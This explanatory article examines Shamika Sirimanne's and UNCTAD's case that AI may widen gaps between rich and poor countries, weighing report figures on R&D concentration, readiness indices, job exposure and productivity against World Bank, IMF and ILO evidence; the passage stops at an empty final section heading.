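# Shamika Sirimanne and UNCTAD's case for inclusive AI in developing countries

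## Who is Shamika Sirimanne, and what part did she play in UNCTAD's work on AI?

Shamika Sirimanne is a development economist who spent about eight years as a director at UN Trade and Development, the United Nations body in Geneva still known by its old initials, UNCTAD. She ran its work on technology and trade logistics. She and UNCTAD argue that artificial intelligence will probably widen the gap between rich and poor countries if governments leave it to the market, and that governments can do something about it. The two fullest statements of that argument date from April 2025. One is UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, subtitled "Inclusive Artificial Intelligence for Development" (the 2025 report). The other is a short opinion article by Sirimanne and Xiaolan Fu, a professor of technology and international development at Oxford. The two overlap a good deal but were written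 by different people.

UNCTAD was founded in 1964. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 195 member states, 522 staff and a regular budget of $84.1 million. The staff figure includes 73 posts that UN budget cuts abolished in January 2026. UNCTAD does research, holds meetings where governments try to reach agreement, and gives practical help to countries that ask for it. Governments don't have to follow its advice, and AI companies have no obligations to it.

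The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) is a forum where governments meet once a year to discuss technology policy. UNCTAD has provided its secretariat since 1993, as UNCTAD's Secretary-General, Rebeca Grynspan, recalled in her April 2024 speech to the commission, *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, twenty-seventh session (Opening plenary)*. The CSTD can make recommendations and draft resolutions, but it also cannot bind states or firms, so Sirimanne and UNCTAD rely on others to take the measures they call for.

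### From finance ministries to technology policy

Sirimanne has a doctorate in economics and came to AI through trade and macroeconomic policy. According to *Shamika N. Sirimanne*, an undated official biography from UNCTAD, she worked for the Canadian finance ministry and the World Bank, then led the economic policy team and the flagship economic report at the UN Economic Commission for Africa. She then moved to the equivalent commission for Asia and the Pacific, where she worked on its economic survey and trade programme and finally directed its division for information technology and disaster risk. Her projects there included the Asia-Pacific Information Superhighway, a scheme to improve broadband links across the region, so she was familiar with the question of who has digital infrastructure well before the UN began asking it about AI.

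The official biography gives no dates. The Org's *Shamika Sirimanne*, an entry in a commercial staff directory, lists her at Finance Canada from 1997 to 2001, at the Africa commission from 2001 to 2005 and at UNCTAD from June 2016. The years are plausible and fit the order of posts in the official account, but they rest on that one entry.

At UNCTAD she directed the Division on Technology and Logistics, where one branch handled AI policy and much of her own job was logistics. OECD's 2024 speaker biography, *Shamika N. Sirimanne*, lists duties ranging from shipping, ports and e-commerce to ASYCUDA, the customs software that is UNCTAD's largest technical cooperation programme. In *Review of technical cooperation*, a presentation to member states in October 2024, Sirimanne (2024) put the division's share of UNCTAD's 2023 technical cooperation spending at 61%. Much of that money probably went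 to customs systems.

The directorship also made her head of the CSTD secretariat, a role mentioned in CIMC's speaker biography, *Shamika N. Sirimanne*. In that role, she introduced the UN Secretary-General's report on data for development to the commission on 16 April 2024, according to UNCTAD's list of meeting documents.

### Who wrote the 2025 report

Sirimanne left her post as director of the division five months before the 2025 report appeared, and it would be a mistake to call the report hers. UNCTAD's undated biography and the report's acknowledgements still call her "Director", which can give the impression that she was running the division at the time. UNCTAD's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists her as director "Until 5 November" 2024, and then names two officials, Torbjörn Fredriksson and Angel González Sanz, who took turns as officer-in-charge. UNCTAD still listed the same pair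 in its annual report for 2025.

Sirimanne next became senior adviser to UNCTAD's Secretary-General. It is unclear when she took the post, but she was using the title by early April 2025. Project Syndicate's author page for her co-writer, *Xiaolan Fu*, dates their article to 1 April, two days before the report came out. The Taipei Times (2025) reprinted it on 4 April with "senior adviser" under Sirimanne's name. Arab News' undated columnist page, *Shamika Sirimanne and Taffere Tesfachew*, gives the same title. It is unclear from public sources whether she still held the position in late 2026. By then UNCTAD had an acting Secretary-General, Pedro Manuel Moreno, according to the website for its *World Investment Forum 2026*.

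UNCTAD credits Wai Kit (Jackie) Si Tou and Antonio Vezzani with preparing the report, and González Sanz, who headed the technology and innovation branch, with supervising them. It mentions Sirimanne in one sentence, which misspells her surname and says the report was "initiated under the guidance" of the director. Her role was real but limited. Several of the report's charts use data from mid-2024, so a fair part of the research probably took place while she was in charge. But there is no public record of what she asked for, changed or cut, so it would be wrong to quote the report as her own words.

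The report's acknowledgements list Xiaolan Fu among the outside experts who commented on it. The article that Fu and Sirimanne published that week is therefore not an independent second opinion, because Sirimanne helped to start the UNCTAD project and Fu advised on it.

### The argument in 2021

UNCTAD set out most of the 2025 report's ideas in February 2021, in an earlier edition subtitled "Catching technological waves: Innovation with equity". Sirimanne was director throughout its preparation, but again she did not lead the writing. Clovis Freire, an economist in her division, headed the team.

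The overview of UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2021* begins with the history of inequality between countries. Before the industrial revolution, most people everywhere were about equally poor, and average incomes differed far less between countries. Western Europe, its offshoots such as the United States and Australia, and Japan then pulled further ahead of the rest with each wave of technology, first steam, then steel and electricity, then oil and mass production, then computing. By the estimates UNCTAD used, differences between countries accounted for 28% of global income inequality in 1820 and 85% in 2002, by which time a person's country of birth mattered much more than their class within it.

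The series stops in 2002, and UNCTAD noted that income inequality between countries fell over the following years as China and other large Asian economies grew, though the gap was still growing in absolute terms. Average output per person, at constant prices, rose from $18,670 in 1970 to $45,768 in 2018 in developed economies, and from $1,242 to $5,019 in developing economies. The ratio between them fell from about 15 to about 9, while the difference rose from about $17,400 to about $40,700. The ratio is more useful for judging whether countries are catching up, and the difference for comparing what people can afford. UNCTAD also conceded that economists do not agree on what drives inequality, with war, epidemics, politics and trade all playing a part. Several East Asian countries did catch up, by learning, imitating and then innovating, and the whole policy argument depends on that precedent.

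UNCTAD used a model from the economist Carlota Perez to explain why new technology would widen gaps. In the first phase of a technological revolution, "installation", the technology enters a few core industries, and workers there get ahead of everyone else. In the second, "deployment", it spreads through the economy, but unevenly, so some people wait a long time for the benefits. UNCTAD judged that the world in 2021 was late in the deployment of computers and the internet, and early in the installation of a new group that it named frontier technologies. The 11 technologies in this group included AI, robotics, drones, gene editing and solar power. The United States and China produced between 30% and 70% of the patents and publications in each.

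According to the report, the new wave's effect on poorer countries would depend on national policy and trade. For AI, it would depend on whose data the systems used. In a slide presentation of the report, UNCTAD reasoned that if AI ran mainly on data from the users of digital platforms, the United States and China would gain most because they own the platforms. Other countries with strong manufacturing would also gain if AI ran on data from connected machines. The language models that arrived soon afterwards fit neither case very well, since their developers trained them largely on text from the open web.

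UNCTAD was fairly calm about jobs. It cited estimates that 30% to 50% of jobs in Europe and the United States could be automated within 20 years, and other estimates of 8% to 14%. It pointed out that such forecasts are based on what machines could do, while the decision to buy them depends on the cost of labour. It expected the decline in middle-wage work to be milder in low- and middle-income countries. For those countries, it worried more that multinational firms would use robots to keep production at home, which would slow the move of garment, footwear and simple electronics factories from China to poorer parts of Asia and Africa.

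In its press release for the launch, *New and emerging technologies can foster an inclusive COVID-19 recovery* (2021), UNCTAD therefore asked developing countries to work towards universal internet access, teach the skills that frontier technologies need, and strengthen social protection for workers who might lose their livelihoods. It also asked them to adopt the new technologies while still mastering older ones and diversifying what they produce. Diversifying matters because a country with little industry has few places to use a robot or an AI model. Internationally, UNCTAD wanted easier technology transfer and a larger role for developing countries in debates about rules.

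### What Sirimanne said about it

Sirimanne's comments at the time were sharper than the report. "Technologies are not deterministic. We can shape their pathways for good," she said in the UNCTAD release, adding that there was an obligation to do so. She urged governments to prepare quickly and said that developing countries, especially the least developed, must not miss the technological wave.

She went further in a webinar on 8 April 2021 hosted by CUTS International, a consumer and trade policy group. The group's *Catching Technological Waves* (2021) reports her as saying that no developing country was prepared for the consequences of the new technologies. She also said that the private sector, left to itself, would use them to raise the sales of companies like Amazon and Apple, which could not be trusted to develop ethics. Her remedy was "vigorous civil activism", in which campaigners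 could press for AI that tracks human trafficking or helps to develop vaccines for neglected diseases of the poor. These are the host's paraphrases and may omit some qualifications. As reported, her claim that no developing country was prepared is hard to reconcile with UNCTAD's own ranking of countries' readiness for frontier technologies, in which China came 25th and India did far better than its income would predict.

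Freire, who had led the report, cautioned at the webinar that technology alone could not explain the decline of mid-level jobs, which Sirimanne had linked to it. Another speaker, Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, asked whether the goal was to steer innovation or to promote it. In his view, economies grow by installing new systems. He also asked how much the new wave of technology would do where labour is cheap. A poor country that puts its effort into directing a technology it barely uses may get less of it. UNCTAD's reply is that countries should adopt and steer technology at the same time, which assumes that their governments have the capacity to do both.

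### From eleven technologies to one

In 2021 UNCTAD estimated that the market for the 11 frontier technologies it covered was worth $350 billion in 2018 and would reach $3.2 trillion by 2025. AI made up only $16 billion of the 2018 total and $191 billion of the 2025 forecast, well behind the internet of things and robotics. UNCTAD compiled these figures from market-research firms and press releases, so they are a better guide to what looked important at the time than to actual market sizes. Four years later, UNCTAD forecast an AI market of nearly $5 trillion within a decade, according to eTrade for all, a partnership that UNCTAD leads.

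The focus shifted to AI while Sirimanne was still director. The 2023 edition of the report was about green technologies. The CSTD's main themes in April 2024 were data and scientific cooperation, but Xinhua (2024) reported that AI "took center stage" at the session. The five chapters of the 2025 report all deal with AI, covering the technological frontier, work, countries' preparedness, national policy and international cooperation. Other frontier technologies appear largely as things that AI can improve.

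The 2025 report kept some older tools, including the readiness ranking and a checklist called the "five As" (availability, affordability, awareness, accessibility and ability), which UNCTAD now applies to AI. The treatment of workers changed more. In 2021 most of the concrete proposals were for helping people after they had been harmed, through safety nets, taxes and transfers, along with stronger unions to push up wages. The 2025 report has a section on workers at every stage of an AI system's life, from development to use. It also has a chapter on international rules, which had previously been one request among many.

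By April 2025 the case had come down to four claims:

- A few companies in a few countries dominate AI, and this will widen the gap between rich and poor countries if nothing is done.
- To use AI well, let alone build it, developing countries need infrastructure, data and skills.
- Governments should push AI towards helping workers do their jobs, and away from replacing them.
- Poorer countries should have a real say in the international rules for AI, which a small group of richer ones has mostly been writing.

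Sirimanne and Fu make versions of all four in their article, but their emphasis differs on the second. They find that poorer countries lack infrastructure, skills and resources, and they write about data mainly as something that people and countries should be able to protect.

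## Why does UNCTAD expect AI to widen the gap between countries, and what should they build?

UNCTAD expects AI to widen the gap between countries partly because research spending and computing power are concentrated in a few places. It reports that 100 companies made about 40% of the world's business investment in research and development (R&D) in 2022. About half of them are based in the United States and 13% in China. No other developing country has a company on the list. The United States also has about a third of the world's top 500 supercomputers and more than half of their combined computing power. China has 80 of the 500, with less than a tenth of the computing power of the American machines.

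### How a lead is meant to last

UNCTAD expects the current lead in AI to last partly because training is expensive. The cost of training a leading AI model has grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, or about a thousandfold over eight years, and more than half of it goes on hardware. Few firms in poorer countries can afford that.

Another reason is that a popular AI system attracts users, whose activity produces data that help to improve the system and attract more users. UNCTAD adds that large firms can buy promising rivals, as Alphabet did with the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Modern technologies also have to work with many other systems, so a firm that starts late has more to learn and install before it gains anything. The evidence is a productivity gap between leading and lagging firms, which is widest in digital industries. UNCTAD extends this finding from firms to countries, which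 is a plausible but additional inference.

Access to cloud computing also varies by region. The cloud lets a small business rent computing power that it couldn't afford to buy, but eight companies held about 80% of the world market at the end of 2023. UNCTAD suspects that these companies have little interest in countries that generate little traffic or profit. In mid-2024, the major providers ran 13 cloud infrastructure services in Africa, compared with 168 in Northern America and 190 in China.

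Within a country, the government can tax those who gain from AI and support everyone else. No comparable system exists between countries, so a gap between them is harder to close.

China is a counterexample. Its share of the top 100 R&D investors rose from 2% to 13% between 2012 and 2022, while Japan's fell from 20% to 8%, which shows that latecomers can catch up. But China has an enormous home market and a state that spent heavily on the effort, and it is hard to see Malawi catching up the same way.

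### How good are the figures?

The R&D number is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers R&D of every kind. Software and computer services made up 24% of the top 100's spending in 2022, up from 9% a decade earlier, while pharmaceuticals and biotechnology made up 23%, and cars and car parts 17%. UNCTAD also doesn't make clear what the 40% is a share of. It says that 2,500 companies carried out more than 80% of business R&D, then that 100 companies made 40% of "such investment". If that means 40% of what the 2,500 spent, the top 100's share of the world's business R&D is nearer a third. UNCTAD's text also describes the 13% for China as a share of companies, but its chart shows it as a share of spending.

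The supercomputer list is at best a rough guide to who can train AI. It ranks machines on a standard test of scientific computing, owners choose whether to enter, and many of the private clusters that train AI models are not on it.

UNCTAD's figures on private investment in AI are better evidence than either of these, because they cover AI specifically and are more lopsided than the R&D figures. In 2023 the United States received $67 billion, about 70% of the world total. China came second with $7.8 billion and India tenth with $1.4 billion.

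UNCTAD should drop its comparison between technology companies and Africa. Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft were each worth more than $3 trillion at the end of 2024, close to the annual output of the African continent. However, a company's market value is the price of owning all its future profits, while GDP is what an economy produces in one year. UNCTAD admits this in a footnote and calls the comparison illustrative, but its own news release, *AI's $4.8 trillion future*, leaves out the footnote. So does *An Open Door*, a piece on AI in the Global South from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

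The $4.8 trillion in that headline is a forecast of AI revenue in 2033, up from $189 billion in 2023, a 25-fold increase or about 38% a year. UNCTAD relied on market research, as it did in 2021, and warns of some double counting because technologies such as AI and robotics overlap. The 2021 edition had expected the market to reach about $189 billion only in 2025. Either the market reached that size two years early or the two editions' sources measured different things.

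The forecast growth rate of 38% a year no longer looks extravagant. At that rate, AI revenue would reach about $500 billion in 2026. In November 2026 Xinhua reported that Nvidia alone had taken in $115.8 billion in one quarter, a rate of about $460 billion a year. The two figures aren't directly comparable because their definitions differ. Nvidia mostly sells chips and equipment to data centres, whose owners then sell AI services, and a market researcher might count the chips, the services or both. UNCTAD's argument is about who will get the money, which the forecast doesn't show.

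### Infrastructure, data and skills

UNCTAD tells governments to work on three "leverage points": infrastructure, data and skills. Infrastructure means electricity, internet connections and computing power. Developers use data to train AI systems and adapt them to local purposes. Skills range from basic digital literacy to the ability to design new models.

UNCTAD treats computing power, data and skills together because each makes the others more useful. More computing power lets developers process larger and more complex data sets. Better data give them more to train on and can help them find wasted computing power. Skilled people write algorithms that get more out of both. A shortage of one also limits the others, although UNCTAD says less about this. For example, a country that buys servers but has no local-language data and nobody to run the servers gets little use from them.

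A country's needs depend on whether it wants to adopt AI or develop it. For adoption, UNCTAD lists electricity, ordinary internet access, devices, data from the relevant field and basic skills. Developing AI requires data centres, fast networks, large and varied data sets, and specialists. UNCTAD accepts that some developing countries may do better to start by adopting and adapting AI.

It then sorts countries by their capacity for each. "Leaders" score high on both adoption and development, and "laggards" low on both. "Practitioners" are good at adoption only, "creators" at development only. The dividing lines are the global averages of two stand-in measures, and UNCTAD repeats the exercise for each leverage point:

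| | Stand-in for adoption | Stand-in for development |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Share of people online | Investment in telecoms services |
| Data | Price of fixed broadband relative to income | Fixed-broadband traffic |
| Skills | Share of working-age people with tertiary education | Developers on GitHub, relative to working-age population |

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, is a reasonable place to look for developers, but the results are sometimes odd. Hong Kong and Singapore have GitHub accounts equal to 25% and 27% of their working-age populations, and it is implausible that a quarter of the adults there write software. The Maldives and Seychelles are classed as "creators" on skills, but Seychelles is classed as a "practitioner" on infrastructure, so one country can have opposite labels.

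Some of the proxies are also only distantly related to AI. Pakistan counts as a "creator" on data because it has a lot of broadband traffic, but traffic from people watching videos does not give a country an AI industry. Investment in telecoms is also a poor measure of access to AI chips. UNCTAD describes the charts as snapshots and sensibly tells governments to do a fuller assessment of their own. The labels are best treated as a starting point for discussion.

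Some countries have already made progress. Over about a decade, China cut the price of fixed broadband from around 5% of average income to 0.5% by letting in new providers, subsidising networks and capping prices. Egypt went from 6 submarine cables in 2009 to 13 in 2020. The number of developers on GitHub grew by more than 40% in one year in Nigeria, Ghana and Kenya.

### The readiness index, and what it says about India

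UNCTAD also has an older, broader measure, the frontier technologies readiness index, which dates from its 2021 report. In UNCTAD's release for that report, Sirimanne said these technologies could worsen inequality and widen the digital divide, but could also transform progress towards the UN's development goals.

The index now covers 170 economies and uses nine indicators in five groups:

- **ICT:** share of people online; average download speed.
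- **Skills:** expected years of schooling; share of workers in high-skill jobs.
- **R&D:** number of scientific papers on frontier technologies; number of patents.
- **Industry:** high-technology goods as a share of goods exports; digitally deliverable services as a share of services exports.
- **Finance:** domestic credit to the private sector as a share of GDP.

To build the index, UNCTAD first fills gaps in the data with each country's latest available figure. It then puts every indicator on a common scale by subtracting the average, dividing by the standard deviation and rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1. Next, it uses principal component analysis, a statistical method that merges indicators which tend to move together. Three components keep over 80% of the variation in the data. UNCTAD weights them at 50%, 35% and 15%, then rescales the total so that the top country scores 1 and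 the bottom one 0. Sierra Leone's score of 0.00 therefore means that it came last, not that it has no capacity.

India ranks 36th overall, 76 places better than its rank for income per person. It is 3rd in R&D and 10th in industry, but 70th in finance, 99th in ICT and 113th in skills. The spread is partly real and partly a result of how UNCTAD counts. The R&D indicators are totals, which favours a country of 1.4 billion people, while the ICT and skills indicators are averages or shares, so population size doesn't help. The index also reflects the fact that India has a great many researchers but far more people with little schooling or a poor internet connection.

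This mix is a reasonable warning to governments that excellent laboratories alone will not spread AI through the economy. A minister cannot use it to decide whether the next billion rupees should go to rural broadband or secondary schools, because it doesn't measure costs or returns. It also has no indicator for computing power, reliable electricity or actual use of AI.

The Indian government site IndBiz headlined its article *India climbs to 36th in global frontier tech readiness*. The 2025 table does show India rising from 48th in 2022, but UNCTAD warns readers not to compare its ranks with those calculated in earlier years, because the data, weights and number of countries have changed. China's move from 25th in the 2021 edition to 21st in the 2025 edition is therefore not evidence of progress.

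The index gives only mixed support for a widening gap. *Moving Fast with Frontier Technologies*, an undated article about an earlier edition by the UN's industrial development agency (UNIDO), found that the gaps between groups of countries were wide but starting to narrow. In the 2025 edition, the average rank of the least developed countries hardly changed, moving from 147th to 146th. UNCTAD fears what AI will do next, and a general index of this kind can't show whether that fear is justified.

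### Who has a plan?

Governments had published 89 national AI strategies by the end of 2023, according to UNCTAD, citing Stanford University's AI Index. Two-thirds of developed countries had one. Only 6 of the 89 came from least developed countries, a group of about 45. UNCTAD worries that countries without a strategy will end up following rules and priorities that suit others.

Little had changed by August 2026, when the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* found that very few low-income countries had published an AI strategy. (Low-income countries are a smaller group than the least developed countries, so the two findings are not strictly comparable.) Several African governments have adopted strategies or are drafting them. But having a strategy does not mean a government can manage AI well. More than half of the government agencies the Bank surveyed in low- and lower-middle-income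 countries had no way to evaluate how well their AI systems performed.

### The case for worrying less about the race

The World Bank is much more optimistic about the same concentration. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, calls AI a "lifeline" for developing economies. The Bank argues that because a few companies have spent billions of dollars on advanced models, everyone else can now adapt the results without repeating the expense.

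AI is also spreading much faster than earlier technologies. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. In a survey of six developing economies, one in five small firms already used AI chatbots, only modestly below the US share.

Useful tools can be cheap. In Ghana, a maths tutor called Rori works by text message on basic phones, and pupils gained nearly a full year of learning for as little as $5 each. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts saved some small farmers as much as $560. The Bank recommends that countries adopt existing tools, adapt them to local conditions, and leave frontier models for later. They should buy from several countries and make sure they can swap one system for another, so that they don't depend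 on one supplier.

The Bank's case is strong, and experience with actual products supports it better than UNCTAD's concentration figures support the opposite. But the Bank's main claim is that developing countries will be better off with AI than without it, while UNCTAD's is that rich countries will gain more, so both can be true. The traffic figure also covers middle-income countries, not the poorest.

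The World Bank also warns, in its press release *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), that AI could widen gaps between countries unless governments act. The UN Development Programme had devoted a report to divergence between countries in December 2025. The Bank and UNCTAD largely agree that countries should first build power, connections, skills and local data. They disagree mainly about how much it matters that foreigners own the models.

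*Unlocking the Potential*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026), estimates that AI could raise productivity in sub-Saharan Africa by between 0.2% and 2.1% over a decade, depending on how well countries prepare. The low figure applies if today's conditions continue, with scarce electricity, few skilled workers and slow adoption. The high figure applies if AI spreads faster and to more of the economy, and it could mean about 4% more GDP in total. The team stresses that the 0.2% is not a forecast. If the estimates are even roughly right, UNCTAD is correct that foundations determine most of the outcome and that doing nothing could leave the region further behind.

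David Grigorian (2026) points out in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that public debt is already high in much of the developing world and that governments often measure the full cost of AI industrial policy poorly. Writing for the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, he recommends that they adopt AI by governing better and making it easier for businesses to use it. This is a fair objection to UNCTAD, whose long list of things to build doesn't include cost estimates.

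Building data centres to sell computing power abroad is risky, even for a country with cheap electricity. Lokshin (2026) tested the strategy in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper, using a trade model of 85 countries. Production costs differ between countries by only 12% to 20%, because hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at world prices. Modest worries about regulation, finance or trust are enough to cancel a cost advantage of that size. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded from a financial model of data centres that the time it takes to get a power connection matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. Governments offer the incentives anyway, including one tax holiday for foreign cloud and data centre firms that runs until 2047. The World Bank fears a race to the bottom, in which the public carries the risk and the firms keep much of the return.

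### Do open-weight models change the picture?

It is harder to treat control of the best models as a large part of the problem now than when UNCTAD wrote its report, because of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them was only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A university in Nairobi can run a model close to the frontier without anyone's permission. Developers are already building regional models, such as SEA-LION for the languages of South-East Asia, on top of open ones.

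So UNCTAD's argument about access to models has weakened a good deal, though its argument about ownership has weakened less. The leading open-weight model is Chinese, so its users still depend on one of the two countries UNCTAD was worried about. They can keep what they have downloaded, but they have no right to the next version.

Schindler and colleagues note that even where open models lower the cost of entry, the chips, data centres and cloud services for advanced systems may stay expensive, concentrated and subject to geopolitics. The concentration argument is now strongest for this infrastructure, which is why UNCTAD also wants shared computing facilities. Renting computing power helps, but a country that rents from one of eight cloud companies still depends on that company.

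Small models avoid much of this problem, since some can run offline on almost any hardware. But the poorest countries still lack more basic infrastructure. According to the World Bank, nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds have no dependable internet access.

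## Can AI be steered to help workers rather than replace them?

Sirimanne's fullest statement about AI is an article she and Fu published with Project Syndicate in April 2025, much of it about AI's purpose. They argue that governments and campaigners have to change the incentives of the people who build AI, because its effects "will not naturally bend toward inclusion or equity".

In the text that the Taipei Times carried, Sirimanne and Fu argue that companies focus on automating work and exploiting personal data because doing so is profitable. The few countries that lead in AI are spending billions of dollars on applications that replace labour, and instability tends to follow where jobs disappear. Governments add to the problem because they often award subsidies for technical merit and efficiency, with little thought for the effects on society. Sirimanne and Fu give the example of household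 robots. Ageing societies could use machines that help with daily living or chronic illness, but developers concentrate on making robots run, jump and dodge obstacles outdoors.

They want governments to move money towards AI for education, health and the climate, on the principle that "AI should empower, not replace, human workers." They don't trust venture capitalists to do this alone. In their view, the $131.5 billion in venture capital invested in start-ups in 2024 largely went to "overhyped" ideas such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any mental work a person can. They also expect public pressure, and cite women's suffrage and the civil rights movement as changes that began with grassroots campaigns.

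This short opinion piece offers little evidence. Sirimanne and Fu give no figure for how much AI investment goes into automation and name no subsidy programme. They also don't explain how an official would recognise an application that empowers workers. UNCTAD's 2025 report provides more evidence.

### How many jobs could AI affect?

UNCTAD says AI could affect 40% of jobs worldwide. The figure comes from a 2024 IMF study by Cazzaniga and colleagues and measures exposure, the share of workers in occupations whose tasks AI could do or help with. It is not a forecast of how many will lose their jobs.

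UNCTAD divides the exposed jobs into those open to automation, where AI does the work instead of the worker, and those open to augmentation, where AI helps the worker do it better. It also gives a separate estimate for generative AI, which produces text, images and code, alongside the IMF figures. This estimate draws on research at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency.

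| Share of employment | Advanced or high-income | Emerging or middle-income | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI: automation | 33% | 24% | 18% |
| All AI: augmentation | 27% | 16% | 8% |
| Generative AI: automation | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Generative AI: augmentation | 13.2% | 13.7% | 11.4% |

Rich countries have more jobs exposed to AI on both the IMF's and the ILO's measures, because more of their people do office work. But the two measures give opposite results on whether more jobs in low-income countries are open to automation or to augmentation. On the IMF's figures, more than twice as many are open to automation as to augmentation, while on the ILO's, almost none are open to automation.

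Much of the difference between the IMF and ILO estimates comes from how the researchers classified jobs. The IMF team asked whether an exposed occupation has features that protect it, such as responsibility for other people's safety, and UNCTAD counts exposed occupations without such features under automation. The ILO team scored individual tasks and counted a job as at risk only if AI could do nearly all of its tasks. The IMF figures are therefore a poor guide to how many workers AI could replace outright.

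The ILO revised its method in 2025. It scored nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations, using a survey of 1,640 workers, expert review and AI models. Each occupation now falls into one of four grades of exposure, depending on its average score and how much its tasks differ. About a quarter of the world's workers have some exposure under the new index, but only 3.3% are in the top grade, according to Párraga Pérez's summary, *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (2025). UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) presents this exposure as a threat in its headline, but goes on to explain that transformation is more likely.

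According to the latest World Bank estimates, generative AI puts 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 4.5% in developing countries. The shares of jobs that could become meaningfully more productive are much closer, at 18.7% and 16.2%. These figures support UNCTAD's view that generative AI offers poorer countries more help than harm, at least in theory.

### Why the harm may arrive first

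*Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) gives a good reason to doubt UNCTAD's suggestion that developing countries might have time to learn from what happens in richer ones. It estimates exposure to AI in 135 countries and, for a smaller group, checks which workers have internet access. Clerks and other office workers whose jobs AI could automate are mostly online already, even in poor countries, so their employers could replace them fairly quickly. Many of the people AI could help are offline.

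In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed to generative AI, but only a tenth of the people in those jobs have internet access, so just 1.2% of the workforce is both exposed and able to use the technology. Nearly every shop assistant in Poland is online, compared with 4.3% of those in Guinea-Bissau.

The few jobs at risk are also disproportionately important. In poor countries, clerical jobs make up a large share of the good jobs, and in today's rich countries they helped many women into paid work. If AI removes these jobs early, poor countries may lose this route into paid work before most people have had a chance to take it.

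Gmyrek and colleagues also think that standard estimates exaggerate the effect of AI in poor countries. Workers there do less analytical work, which generative AI is best at, than people with the same job title in richer countries. This means fewer losses, but also smaller gains.

Job losses from AI in developing countries have been modest so far. The World Bank finds that ChatGPT displaced far more work in high-income countries than elsewhere, and that employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI, though those sectors may have been expanding anyway. In July 2026, the ILO counted nearly 80 million workers in exposed occupations in South-East Asia, or 22.9% of employment, but saw little sign of large-scale layoffs, as the Thai news site RYT9 reported in *ILO ชี้ AI กระทบแรงงานเกือบ 80 ล้านคนในเอเชียตอ.เฉียงใต้* (2026).

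In the United States, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 13% relative to less exposed workers of the same age, according to research that Gmyrek and colleagues cite. The World Bank finds that generative AI is already changing jobs in South Asia, especially at firms with links to global markets.

Figures on job exposure to AI don't capture one threat to developing countries, including those in South Asia. Many countries have grown by selling goods and services made with cheap labour. Suppose a task costs $10 in wages in a rich country and $3 in a poor one, and then a machine becomes able to do it for $2 anywhere. The poor country loses its cost advantage, and the buyer may prefer to keep the work close to home. Workers in the poor country can lose their jobs even if no local employer buys the machine.

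UNCTAD warns that frontier technologies could erode the advantage of low wages in this way. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity* adds that AI may also reduce demand for natural resources, which many other poor countries export. It suggests that governments put more effort into farming and into services such as health care and tourism, where AI is less likely to replace people soon. This is a sensible precaution, though tourism and health care are unlikely to employ as many people as export factories have.

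### Does AI make workers more productive?

UNCTAD concludes from 13 studies of firms that AI can bring "substantial" productivity gains. The estimates run from slightly below zero to about 15%, and several are too imprecise to rule out no effect. In South Korea, the average firm using AI saw no gain, while firms with several plants gained about 15%.

UNCTAD admits in an annex that most of these studies can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of the kind of firm that uses it. Well-run companies adopt new technology early and would probably have done better anyway. UNCTAD also acknowledges that most of the evidence covers early adopters in rich countries. The word "substantial" is too strong for these findings.

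Studies of individual workers are more convincing, because several were experiments. ChatGPT cut the time professionals needed for writing tasks by 37%, and an AI coding assistant cut programmers' time on a task by 56%. The most useful study for developing countries followed customer service agents, some in the Philippines, as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour. New and less skilled agents improved most, apparently because the assistant spread the best agents' habits, and they stayed more productive when the software was down. Customers also treated agents with the assistant better, and fewer of these agents quit.

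Even this near-best case of augmentation might not protect jobs. If each agent handles 14% more problems and the number of problems stays the same, the company needs about 12% fewer agents. UNCTAD notes that the company also has a reason to hire less skilled people at lower wages, and that a later version of the system could replace them altogether.

### What the tools do where there is nobody to replace

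In most of UNCTAD's own cases from developing countries, AI does work that nobody was doing before. One concerns perinatal asphyxia, a lack of oxygen around birth that is among the top three causes of newborn deaths in developing countries. Doctors can usually treat it if they catch it quickly, but the standard test requires a laboratory to analyze a blood sample, and many rural areas don't have one.

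A team in Nigeria built Ubenwa, a phone app that analyzes a newborn's cry for signs of asphyxia. Crying and breathing use the same muscles, so asphyxia changes the sound in ways people may not hear. The team's model, trained on recordings of infants, detected the condition with 86% accuracy.

The app's accuracy is impressive for a phone, but UNCTAD reports no results for treatment or survival. If 10 babies in 1,000 have asphyxia and the app is right 86% of the time for both sick and healthy infants, it would catch about 9 of the 10 and raise roughly 139 false alarms. This may be acceptable if a nurse can follow up easily, but much less so if every alarm means a day's journey to a hospital.

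Armman, a charity in India, sends recorded health advice to pregnant women and new mothers by phone. About 40% of them eventually stop listening, and Armman doesn't have enough staff to call them all. With Google's help, it built a model that predicts who is likely to drop out and who would benefit most from a call. Engagement rose by 30%, according to UNCTAD. Armman's staff still make the calls, and the model helps them use their time better.

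UNCTAD says that many of its cases are small or still pilots. The cases show that useful tools can work around poor infrastructure, but they provide little evidence of what happens to employment when a bank or a call centre adopts AI.

### Can governments do the steering?

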